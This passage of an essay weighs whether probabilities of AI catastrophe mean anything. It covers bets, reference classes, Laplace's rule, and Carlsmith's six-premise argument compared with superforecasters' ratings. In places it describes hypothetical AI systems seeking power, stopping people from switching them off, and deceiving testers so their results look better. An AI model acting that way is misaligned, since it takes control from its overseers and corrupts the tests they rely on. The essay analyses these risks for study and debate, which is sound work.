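Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that a second pessimist, Greg Colbourn, has since accepted the same kind of deal. Caplan paid him $250 in return for an inflation-adjusted $500 if the world survives to 2030. Because the money doubles in under four years, the deal is equivalent to a loan at an interest rate of at least about 19% a year above inflation. Someone who could borrow more cheaply would have no financial reason to accept, though they might want to show publicly that they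 were serious. Caplan adds that he has never met an AI doomer who was borrowing massively to enjoy their final years. This is a fair challenge to anyone who is nearly certain that the world will end by 2030, but someone who gives a 10% chance within ten years would still expect a 90% chance of having to repay the debt.

A bet can reveal more if its payout depends on more than survival. A commenter on the 2017 bet said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and would receive an inflation-adjusted $1,000 if somebody created nonaligned superintelligence and it didn't destroy the world. Ignoring interest, this is a good deal for Yudkowsky only if he thinks that outcome is less than 1% likely.

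Economic growth is easier still to bet on, because both sides can expect to be alive to collect. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 that it won't, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill's side would break even on average if the probability were 60 ÷ (60 + 240), or 20%. If both sides are betting to make money, his side thinks the probability is higher than that and Moll's thinks it is lower. The bet gives a clear meaning to a probability for a single future event, though it doesn't measure anyone's P(doom), because such growth could end well or badly.

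For extinction, we can ask for a comparison instead of a price. If someone thinks an AI catastrophe by 2036 is exactly as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn of 10 red balls and 90 white ones, their credence is 10%.

### Alexander's defence and the Popperian reply

Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) gives five arguments for putting probabilities on unrepeatable events. Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg answered him the same year on their podcast Increments, in *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*. They follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people propose bold theories and try to refute them. They object to treating a hunch as the same kind of quantity as a figure based on data, though they don't defend the frequency view.

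Alexander first argues that numbers are clearer than words. An expert could say it is "very unlikely" that humans will reach Mars by 2050, but she could say the same of Pluto, or of the Andromeda Galaxy, which would require new physics. If she says "about 5%", nobody has to ask how unlikely she means. Spiegelhalter gives a real example of how words can mislead. In 1961 US military chiefs gave a planned invasion of Cuba a 30% chance of success. The report to President Kennedy described this as "a fair chance", and the invasion went ahead and failed.

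Alexander says that giving up numbers would cripple people's ability to communicate. Masrani and Chugg reply that his interpretation of probability cripples it, because a listener who hears two probabilities can't tell that one comes from counting past asteroid impacts and the other from a gut feeling about superintelligence. They are right that the difference matters, but a speaker can fix the problem by saying which number is a guess. Masrani is willing to rate the strength of his beliefs from 1 to 10, as long as nobody calls the rating a probability. Like the bank's credit score, such a rating would rank his beliefs, but a homeowner who rates her belief that her house will flood at 4 out of 10 still doesn't know whether insurance is worth the premium.

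The second argument is about whether a probability can express ignorance. Alexander gives a 50% chance of heads for a fair coin, for a coin biased in an unknown direction, and for an unknown process whose outcomes somebody has arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. He says a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence it is based on can ask. Masrani and Chugg call it insane for 50% to mean both "equally likely" and "I have no idea".

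The difference shows up when new evidence arrives. Suppose each coin lands heads ten times in a row. Someone who is certain that the first coin is fair will still say 50% for the next toss. If they originally considered every possible bias of the other coin equally likely, they should now say 11/12, or about 92%. The subjective view handles both cases correctly, so the shared 50% isn't a contradiction. But Masrani and Chugg have a good point about headlines, because readers can't tell from a bare 10% whether the speaker would still say 10% after next month's news.

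Alexander next points to Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. If they give a 17% chance that Joe Biden will be impeached, an oil trader would do better in the long run by using their number than by picking one at random. He thinks a number that useful should be called the chance of the event. Anyone with a metaphysical objection can call it a "shmrobability" and use it the same way.

Masrani and Chugg question how good the best forecasters are, which is a matter for the evidence on forecasting records. They also distinguish between marginal guarantees, which hold on average, and conditional ones, which hold for a particular kind of case. Imagine a forecaster who gives 17% to 100 questions about elections and 100 about wars. Two of the election events and 32 of the war events happen. That is 34 out of 200, or 17%, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated overall, but 17% was far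 too high for elections and far too low for wars. A good average on political questions therefore wouldn't show that Alexander's 20% for AI destroying humanity is any good. But 17% can be too high for elections only if it means something there, so this objection is about forecasters' skill rather than whether a one-off event can have a probability.

Alexander's fourth argument is a reply to the complaint that people use probabilities as a substitute for reasoning. He says a probability is the result of reasoning, which may be careful or careless. He compares reporting that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gives a 20% chance of catastrophe to reporting that climatologists believe in global warming. We learn that an expert found some arguments convincing, and we can read those arguments ourselves. The comparison is too favorable to P(doom), because AI researchers lack the broad agreement that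 climatologists have.

In reply, Masrani and Chugg cite the forecaster Michael Story, who reports that the British government adviser Dominic Cummings found explanations more useful than forecasts during the pandemic. Officials facing a new disease need to know how it spreads and what would stop it. This is a good argument for giving Bengio's reasons along with his 20%, but not for leaving out the number, because officials who understand how a virus spreads still have to decide how many hospital beds to prepare.

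Finally, Alexander considers whether AI is too hard to model. He agrees that people should hold these probabilities more lightly than those for Mars landings or impeachments, but he thinks a probability is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion. He argues that someone with no knowledge should say 50%, and that since most people find 50% absurd, they must know something, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world.

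The 50% rule is the weakest part of Alexander's essay. The future could be divided into three outcomes: AI kills everyone, AI leaves people alive but powerless, or people stay in control. Under the rule, someone who knows nothing about any of them would have to give each one 50%. That adds up to 150%, so a bookmaker could exploit that person. They could give each outcome a third instead, but only by assuming that these are the right three outcomes to list. Masrani and Chugg are clearly right to insist that people state such assumptions. The rest of Alexander's argument holds up, but it gives no particular figure. He starts with a low probability because technologies rarely destroy the world, then raises it because AI is more dangerous than a typical technology, and how far he raises it is a matter of judgement.

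Masrani proposes a different way to make decisions in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*. People should think of possible actions, criticise them, invent better ones and choose whichever best survives. If more than one is left, they should keep going. This is sensible advice, and a parliament could follow it when comparing AI laws. But suppose a town can afford either a 3-metre sea wall and a new school, or a 4-metre wall and no school. Both plans could survive every criticism except those that depend on how likely a 4-metre flood is.

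Masrani's own position also includes something like a probability. He refuses on principle to put a number on his beliefs, but when asked for his P(doom), he places AI doom in the same category as the Rapture and the Mayan apocalypse. Anyone who hears this will conclude that he considers it extremely unlikely.

A follower of Popper can also accept that single events have probabilities. Popper is often credited with a third interpretation, on which a probability is a physical tendency, like a loaded die's tendency to land on six. On that view, the present world might have some tendency to produce an AI catastrophe, though nobody knows how to measure it. Spiegelhalter finds the idea "semimystical" even when applied to his own risk of a heart attack.

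### Acting as if probability existed

Spiegelhalter doubts that most probabilities exist outside our heads. He makes exceptions for a few systems, such as roulette wheels, large collections of gas molecules and genetic inheritance, and leaves quantum physics aside. A meteorologist can check a forecast of 24 degrees against a thermometer the next day, but has no "probability-ometer" for checking a forecast of a 70% chance of rain, because it either rains or it doesn't.

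He still thinks some probability judgements are better than others. Someone who is 99.9% certain that they can fly off a roof will soon be shown to be a bad judge of probability. Under his favourite definition, adapted from Alan Turing, the events to which a forecaster gives a 70% probability should happen 70% of the time. This can apply to one-off events because the forecaster can give the same probability to many different events. A 10% P(doom) therefore has a meaning as one of the speaker's 10% forecasts, about one in ten of which should come true.

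He concludes that probability probably doesn't exist, but that it is often useful to act as if it did. He bases this mainly on a theorem of de Finetti's. Suppose a doctor is about to give a new drug to a long series of patients, and she thinks the order of the results is irrelevant, so two recoveries followed by a death are exactly as likely as a death followed by two recoveries. De Finetti proved that she should then act as if the drug had an objective but unknown recovery rate, even though she started with only her own beliefs. The theorem doesn't support treating P(doom) this way, because there is no series of AI catastrophes that could come in a different order.

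Costa (2026) accepts much of this but objects, in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST”*, that the "as if" turns probability into a convenient fiction. De Finetti denied that probabilities exist in nature as masses and temperatures do, but he thought rational people had to obey the rules of probability. By contrast, the statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Why probability probably doesn’t exist* (2025), is happy to call probability fictitious, but he says the same of straight lines. The angles of a triangle drawn on the ground don't add up to exactly 180 degrees, because the Earth isn't flat, yet geometry is still useful. Neither writer gives a reason to reject a probability because the event is unique.

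A critic who rejected P(doom) because it concerns a one-off event would also have to reject probabilities for the 2020 US presidential election, next year's ceasefire talks and any particular company's bankruptcy. The critic might answer that elections at least resemble other elections. This resemblance does make an election forecast easier to justify, but the forecast can be justified only if a probability for a single election means something.

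Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed that the probability of a one-off event is meaningless, so their criticism doesn't depend on that claim. A legislator can understand exactly what Hubinger means by "more than 10%" and still ask him why the figure isn't 0.1%.

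## Past cases that might serve as a guide

Hubinger could answer that legislator by counting how many similar events in the past ended in disaster. Such a count can be a good check on a guess. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that there won't be one, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000 (0.007%), roughly 700 times lower. Volcanologists can correct Ed because they know which past events to count, but people disagree about which ones to count for AI.

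### One event, many classes

Suppose a woman asks her surgeon how likely she is to survive an operation. Hospital records show a survival rate of 98% for all patients, 94% for those with diabetes, and 99% for those who exercise regularly. She has diabetes and cycles to work every day, but the hospital has treated too few diabetic cyclists to calculate a rate for them. Her case illustrates the reference class problem, in which one event belongs to many classes with different base rates and nothing about the event determines which class to use.

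The frequency view had this problem with Hájek's chance of living to 80. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, he argues that versions of the other main interpretations of probability have it as well. On the classical view, a probability is the share of equally possible outcomes in which the event happens, so it depends on how we divide up the outcomes. On the logical view, it measures how strongly some evidence supports a claim, so the woman's figure changes if we leave the cycling out of the evidence. If a probability is a physical tendency, we have to say whether the tendency belongs to the operation in general or to this surgeon operating on this patient.

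On the subjective view, the woman might avoid this problem, because she could pick any credence she liked and still be coherent. But that credence would be a poor guide to whether she should have the operation. Devanesan (2023) argues in *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* that calling a probability a credence doesn't tell a doctor which facts about the patient should constrain it. People who defend P(doom) as a credence also have to choose which facts should constrain it.

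Choosing a reference class is easier when you make many predictions at once. If two methods give different survival chances for thousands of patients, the hospital can check which method did better on the patients they disagree about. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that statistical tools can reduce the problem this way across many cases but can't solve it for a single case. P(doom) is an estimate about a single case. *By what metric do you judge a reference class*, a question on a rationalist forum, points out that you can almost always choose a class that gives the result you want. The questioner offered $100 to anyone who could solve the problem before 2022.

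### What people compare AI with

The extinction of mammal species is the comparison with the best data. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, cite fossil studies whose highest median estimate is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years. That would give one species a chance of about 0.018% per century. They also calculated a limit for humans from how long we have already survived. If the yearly risk is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, humans would have had only a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true risk is probably lower. The limit depends on when we start the clock:

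| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly risk probably below | Risk per century below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.11% |
| Modern human fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 0.07% |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% |

This class covers extinction, but not from the relevant causes, because Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues deliberately left out dangers that people create. They warn that no similar guarantee covers risks our ancestors never faced. The past may be too reassuring even about natural risks. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports a caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum that the survival record doesn't account for how old threats might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation. The class also omits catastrophes that people survive,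 such as one that leaves humans alive only in zoos, with no control over their future.

Earlier general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, resemble AI in a different way. They spread through the whole economy and made some people's skills worthless, but none of them wiped out humanity. There is no standard list of these technologies, so the number of catastrophes is zero but there is no agreed number of cases to divide it by. These technologies also lack the feature that worries Hubinger most, the ability to design better versions of themselves.

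More recent inventions make the record less reassuring. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". From those odds, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if one nuclear war in a thousand caused human extinction, the extinction risk that year was more than four times their most cautious limit for all natural causes combined. Both inputs are guesses, so the calculation illustrates how new technology could change the extinction rate but does not provide a measured rate for nuclear weapons.

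Industrial accidents resemble AI risk in another way, because companies under commercial pressure sometimes lose control of dangerous things they have built. But an industrial plant can't copy itself or deceive the people trying to contain an accident, as an AI system might. No industrial accident has come close to killing everyone either, so a forecaster would have to extrapolate from much smaller disasters.

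titotal shows how badly this can go by using terrorist attacks, for which there are far more data. Researchers had compiled more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that the number of deaths followed a power law, a pattern in which attacks with ten times as many deaths are rarer by a constant factor. Extending the line to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. titotal doesn't believe the figure. The data cover about three powers of ten, and the extrapolation adds another seven. The slope also changed over the period, with an exponent anywhere from 1.5 to 3. Over seven powers of ten, that difference alone changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion.

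Sceptics often prefer to compare P(doom) with earlier predictions of doom, such as von Foerster's date for humanity crushing itself to death. People have warned for half a century that population growth might cause civilisation to collapse, but researchers now increasingly expect the world's population to peak and start falling this century, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins. The base rate of success for predictions of human extinction is zero, which is a good reason not to treat sincere belief in a prediction as strong evidence for it. But this comparison groups predictions by how they sound, so it includes both an astrologer's prophecy and a physicist's calculation, which we would want to check in completely different ways.

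More often, people who worry about AI compare it with cases in which a more capable group displaced a less capable one. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues note that our own lineage probably drove some other human species to extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived. Unlike the other classes, these cases involve an encounter with something that has abilities of its own. But people design AI systems and test early versions of them, which Neanderthals didn't do with *Homo sapiens*, and the epidemics in the Americas had nothing to do with the Europeans' intelligence.

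This class has no settled base rate either. The extinction rate is 100% if we count only the other human species that shared the planet with ours, but most of the mammal species that have lived alongside humans still exist. A pessimist and an optimist could each choose the group that supports their view and say it shows what happens when a smarter species appears.

### Estimating a rate from no catastrophes

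Several of these classes contain no catastrophes at all. Dividing zero by the number of cases gives a risk of 0%, which is too confident, since a driver who has never had an accident can still have one tomorrow. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a formula, the rule of succession, that avoids this. If something has happened s times in n cases, the probability that it will happen in the next case is:

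(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The formula follows from assuming that, before we see any cases, every possible rate is equally likely. It also gave the 11/12 for the coin of unknown bias after ten heads in ten tosses.

Suppose one historian lists 10 technologies that transformed the world economy, none of which caused an existential catastrophe. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a probability of 1/12, or 8.3%, that the next one will. Another historian counts important inventions more generously and lists 100, also without a catastrophe, so the rule gives 1/102, or about 1.0%. The first estimate is about eight times the second only because the historians used different criteria for what to count.

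Counting years instead of inventions doesn't help, because the result depends on when the count starts. If nothing has gone wrong in n years, the same assumption gives a chance of m/(n + m + 1) that something will go wrong in the next m. For the next ten years, that chance is 0.005% based on the 200,000-year human record, about 12% based on the 70 years since AI became a research field in 1956, and 67% based on the four years since the release of ChatGPT.

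Nobody should believe the 67%, and the 8.3% has the same weakness, because both come mostly from the rule's starting assumption. With no cases, the rule gives 1/2, the same 50% that Alexander recommends to someone who knows nothing, and a short record lowers that figure only a little. The rule also treats the next case as interchangeable with the earlier ones, as the doctor in de Finetti's theorem treated her patients. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be far more or far less dangerous than electricity has no reason to accept the result.

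### The missing extinctions

A record kept by humans can never include human extinction. Imagine 1,000 planets whose inhabitants each develop ten dangerous technologies. If each technology has a 10% chance of killing everyone on its planet, about 350 populations survive all ten. If the chance is 0.1%, about 990 survive. In both cases, all the survivors' records show ten technologies and no extinctions. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

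The effect also partly explains why every recorded prediction of doom has been wrong, since nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction.

For natural risks, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think the bias is small. They modelled the possibility that humans had to survive for a long time before they could develop science and study their own past. In their simplest model, science becomes possible after a single chance event, such as a mutation that allows complex language. Even if that event normally takes billions of years, their limits on extinction risk rise by less than a factor of two. If the risk had been very high, most of the few populations that survived to develop science would have done so early, and would look back on a shorter history than ours.

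The argument fails if science always takes almost the same amount of time to develop, because then every surviving population has a long history, no matter how dangerous its world is. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues find this implausible because the timing seems to vary a lot. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. They can also compare their limits with the extinction rates of other mammals, which don't depend on whether humans survived.

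For powerful technologies we have neither check. Nuclear weapons are less than a century old, and no other species has built any.

### Why asteroids are easier

Narayanan and Kapoor accept estimates of asteroid risk, even though no human has seen a large asteroid hit the Earth, because the estimates combine counts of small impacts with physics. Published estimates suggest that asteroids at least 1 km across hit the Earth about once every 500,000 years, and those at least 5 km across about once every 6 million years.

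Astronomers can then improve on the base rate. One impact every 500,000 years implies a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. But astronomers have tracked about 95% of the asteroids larger than 1 km, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins put the resulting estimate for the coming century at 1 in 120,000. The estimate is lower mostly because the tracked asteroids aren't on course to hit us.

Even here, the data are much better for impacts than for extinction. Scientists disagree about whether anyone would survive an asteroid like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs, and titotal points out that we have no reliable way to estimate our chances of deflecting one. Geological records can be ambiguous too. One published estimate is that a supervolcano ejects at least 1,000 cubic kilometres of material once every 1.1 million years, while another is once every 17,000 years.

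Physics can also supply a reference class for something nobody has done before. Before a particle collider in New York started operating, some people feared that its collisions could create a black hole or another runaway process that would destroy the Earth. Physicists' estimates of the risk ranged widely, from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in 50 million. But cosmic rays had already been colliding frequently at much higher energies without disaster, and those collisions are relevant because the same laws govern them. We know of no comparable natural record for superintelligent machines.

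A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* raised a further difficulty, which is that it is hard to say what the risk from AI would be if nobody did anything about it. Asteroids arrive whatever people do, so we can estimate the danger first and then ask how much a defence would reduce it. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies already try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product.

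### Tetlock's reply

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose forecasting research gave us the word "superforecaster", thinks we can find a reference class even for an event that has never happened before. "Nothing is 100% 'unique,'" according to Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*. His standard example is Grexit, the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left, but Tetlock says a forecaster could have treated Grexit as a failed negotiation, a state withdrawing from an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion.

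These classes contain real cases. Reinhart (2015), in *Lessons for Greece*, studied forcible currency conversions from 1982 onwards and argued that a default doesn't inevitably lead to a new currency. Jones (2015) reported that the consultancy Oxford Economics had counted more than 70 currency union break-ups since 1945, only three of which involved countries about as developed as Greece, which in the end kept the euro. The break-ups show what tends to happen after a country leaves, but not how likely it is to leave. To estimate that, a forecaster would also need to know how many currency unions came under strain and held together.

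Narayanan and Kapoor quote Tetlock's example and largely agree with him. They write that AI catastrophe has no reference class because it is "an event like no other", but add that this is a matter of degree. They disagree with Tetlock about how widely his method applies. They consider animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, and conclude that we can learn nothing from these about whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

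They are right that no existing class supports a particular percentage for those two questions, but "anything" goes too far. The history of industrial accidents is some evidence about how often companies follow their own safety rules when a competitor is catching up, and that affects the chance of losing control. Tetlock's argument makes too much of past cases. It shows that a forecaster can always find a class, but not what to do when different classes suggest different probabilities.

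One way to test a reference class is to switch to another reasonable one and see how much the estimate changes. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the estimate for car accidents might change by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, the classes in this section give estimates from about 0.01% per century to 100%. Natural plagues fall somewhere between car accidents and AI on this test. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* takes a base rate of about 25% per century from historical records, or 20% between now and 2100, then notes that medicine has improved since most of those centuries. Forecasters can disagree about how much to subtract for better medicine, but they have a rough starting point.

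### What an informative class would need

Lohn (2026) remarks in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that there is "fortunately" little empirical evidence for estimating the chance of catastrophe. The most direct evidence would be AI catastrophes themselves, which we wouldn't want to wait for. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far wouldn't help much either. titotal expects that this would probably produce a tiny probability of extinction that applied only to present systems.

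A more informative class would contain many occasions on which an AI system had the ability and the opportunity to escape its developers' control. Researchers would have to record the occasions when nothing happened as well as the failures, and decide what to count before seeing the results. If they ran the same tests on each new generation of models, they could see whether failures became more or less common as the models became more capable. They could use a steady trend much as astronomers use their counts of small impacts.

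In place of the physics, researchers would also need a well-tested theory of when results from weaker AI systems carry over to stronger ones, and of how a failure that people can contain becomes one that they can't. An asteroid ten times as wide as another obeys the same laws, but a model that can deceive its testers may behave differently from one that can't, and its test results may look better because it can deceive them. Without such a theory, a forecaster who wants a number has to estimate the separate steps towards a catastrophe and combine them.

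## Estimates built from a chain of premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to do this for AI. His paper *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) lists six premises that would together mean AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He gives each premise a probability and multiplies the six probabilities.

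He worries about AI systems that make and carry out plans. Money, computing power and influence would probably help such a system whatever its goal, and so would stopping people from switching it off. If its goals conflict with ours, it has a reason to take power from us and keep it.

The multiplication works only if each probability takes the earlier premises for granted:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 if 1) × P(3 if 1 and 2) × … × P(6 if 1 to 5)

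| By 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises are true | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what gaining power over people would do for those plans | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
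| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for each number. His 65% for the first premise is his own forecast of AI progress, informed by Open Philanthropy's research and by expert opinion, and he invites readers to substitute their own. He puts the third at only 40% partly because developers will be watching for deception, and because training systems hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. The fifth involves a very big jump, since a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the world recovered from Katrina.

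He made the report public in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He doesn't say in the report which probabilities he changed, but even if the first two premises were certain, the other four would multiply to only 9.9%. Faster AI progress therefore can't account for the whole revision. He must also have raised the probability of at least one later premise, or allowed more for catastrophes that don't fit the chain.

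Small changes to the premises' probabilities change the result a lot. Raising every probability by ten percentage points, with the last capped at 100%, gives a product of about 13%, while lowering each by ten points gives about 1.6%. Few people could say confidently whether a claim like the third premise is 40% or 50% likely. When Carlsmith tried low and high values, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

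### The same premises, rated by superforecasters

The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to rate the same premises. They first worked alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and made their final forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith, whose employer paid for the project, reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*:

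| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are feasible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. The first four multiply to about 10% for them and 14% for him, so they nearly agree on how likely power-seeking AI is to do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. They disagree about whether people would then regain control, and about how bad it would be if they didn't. The final estimates, 5% for Carlsmith and 1% for the superforecasters, don't show where they disagree.

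Carlsmith regards the last premise as largely a question of ethics, and he sees less reason to defer to good forecasters on it. Replacing only the superforecasters' answer to that premise with his 95% raises the product of their answers from 0.2% to 0.5%. Most of the remaining gap between their result and his comes from the fifth premise.

That 0.2% is lower than the 1% they gave overall, and part of the difference may come from multiplying medians. For example, three forecasters might judge two premises, with Ann giving them 10% and 90%, Ben 90% and 10%, and Cat 5% each. The median for each premise is 10%, and multiplying the medians gives 1%. But Ann and Ben would each put the chance that both premises are true at 9%, and Cat would put it at 0.25%, so the median forecaster's answer is 9%.

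The forecasters may also have been inconsistent. They gave an 80% chance that the kind of systems Carlsmith describes would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance of AGI by then. The two answers are compatible because the definitions differ, but Carlsmith wonders whether the definitions differ enough to justify such a gap.

He became somewhat more sceptical of his own view after the project, but he didn't move far towards theirs. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to trust their record on such distant questions.

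### Why a long chain can give too low a figure

Yudkowsky thinks estimates of this kind tend to be too low, and calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. According to the forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, people find middling probabilities reasonable, so someone who splits an event into enough steps and slightly underestimates each one can make almost anything look unlikely.

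One cause is that people are reluctant to assign probabilities as high as 99%. For a letter to get from Lisbon to Leeds, somebody has to empty the postbox, sort the letter, drive it to the airport and so on. A person who lists ten such steps and cautiously gives each a 90% chance will conclude that the letter has a 35% chance of arriving.

People also forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate each later one. Suppose half the students on a course are well prepared and pass any exam 90% of the time, while the others pass 10% of the time. Every exam has a pass rate of 50%, so a careless forecaster would give a random student a 12.5% chance of passing three in a row. The right answer is 36.5%, because a student who passes the first exam is probably well prepared. That student has an 82% chance of passing the second, and anyone who passes both has an 89% chance of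 passing the third. Multiplying gives the right answer if the forecaster uses 50%, 82% and 89% instead of 50% for every exam.

Carlsmith's fourth premise resembles the first exam. If AI systems did a trillion dollars of damage, we would have learned that companies and governments had failed to act on earlier warnings, and we should expect them to cope worse with whatever came next. A forecaster who pictures today's institutions in an ordinary year will give the fifth premise too low a probability. Carlsmith tries to allow for this, saying that things would be "looking dire" by that point.

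A catastrophe might also happen in a way that isn't on the list. Carlsmith accepts that his figure is a lower bound even for power-seeking AI before 2070, since someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His figure also excludes catastrophes in which people misuse AI.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised the fallacy in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. In an appendix to his report, Carlsmith splits the argument into three premises and gives them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, again making about 5%. Soares gave the same premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which makes 77%. He thought even 77% was a bit low, partly because he had written the numbers down quickly and probably hadn't allowed for the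 fallacy. Because the premises are the same, the difference between the two estimates comes from the much higher probabilities Soares gave them, not from the number of premises.

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a contest run by a philanthropic fund, gives some evidence of how large the effect is. It surveyed 42 people from the community that follows AI risk. When asked directly for the chance that out-of-control AGI would cause a catastrophe if somebody built it, they gave an average of 23.2%. Multiplying their average answers for six separate steps gave 18.7%. The difference is in the direction Yudkowsky would predict, but it is small compared with the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith, and it doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth.

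Pessimists can make the opposite mistake. If we list ten independent ways in which AI might destroy us and give each a modest-sounding 5%, the chance that at least one happens is 40%. If we instead list ten things that must all go right and give each 80%, multiplying them gives only an 11% chance of survival. That second calculation is as vulnerable as Carlsmith's to ignored correlations, because a world competent enough to get the first few things right would probably get most of the others right too.

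A single direct guess avoids both mistakes, but Carlsmith argued in an online discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that it can hide how many separate things would have to happen. A forecaster can at least estimate the probability both ways and investigate if the answers differ.

### Pinker's objection

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks chains of this kind make catastrophe seem too plausible. In a 2023 exchange quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, he complains that people who worry about AI keep "throwing in one dubious assumption after another" until they are far from anything people have experienced. He says each assumption compounds their ignorance, and that they ignore the countless physical and human obstacles.

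This is hard to sustain as an argument that the resulting number is too high, because each doubtful premise makes the product smaller. Six premises with a 50% probability each give a product of 1.6%. If Pinker finds Carlsmith's premises more doubtful than Carlsmith does, he can enter lower probabilities and get a lower result.

The objection applies more strongly to someone who tells the story without numbers. A story made of six plausible-sounding steps can easily sound plausible, even when the chance that all six are true is small. Putting a probability on each step is a remedy for the problem Pinker describes.

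He is also right that errors can compound. If Carlsmith's six probabilities were each too high by a factor of 1.5, his answer would be about 11 times too high. If each were off by that factor in a random direction, the errors would partly cancel, and the answer would typically be off by a factor of less than three. When one person supplies every number, the errors could all run in the same direction, because an anxious or complacent temperament could affect every estimate. Carlsmith says that the people he talks to most about AI risk are friends and colleagues who already worry about it, and he expects this to bias him in ways he can't easily correct.

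He also shares a version of Pinker's other complaint. The whole scenario strikes him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that visions of the future like this are usually wrong. He says he has tried to allow for that in his numbers, but doesn't say how.

### A range for every premise

Carlsmith gives one number for each premise, but *'Dissolving' AI Risk* uses the survey answers to give each step a range of possible values, a method borrowed from a paper on why we have seen no aliens. It concludes that the best estimate of the risk is about 1.6%, and that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. These figures are surprisingly low, since multiplying the average answers from the same survey gives 18.7%.

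The same beliefs can produce both figures, as in the case of a smuggler who has to get past four checkpoints. Each checkpoint has either a lax guard, who lets 90% of smugglers through, or a strict one, who lets 10% through. The smuggler thinks each checkpoint is equally likely to have either kind of guard, independently of the others.

| Lax guards | How likely this is | Chance of getting through |
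|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 66% |
| 3 | 4 in 16 | 7.3% |
| 2 | 6 in 16 | 0.81% |
| 1 | 4 in 16 | 0.09% |
| 0 | 1 in 16 | 0.01% |

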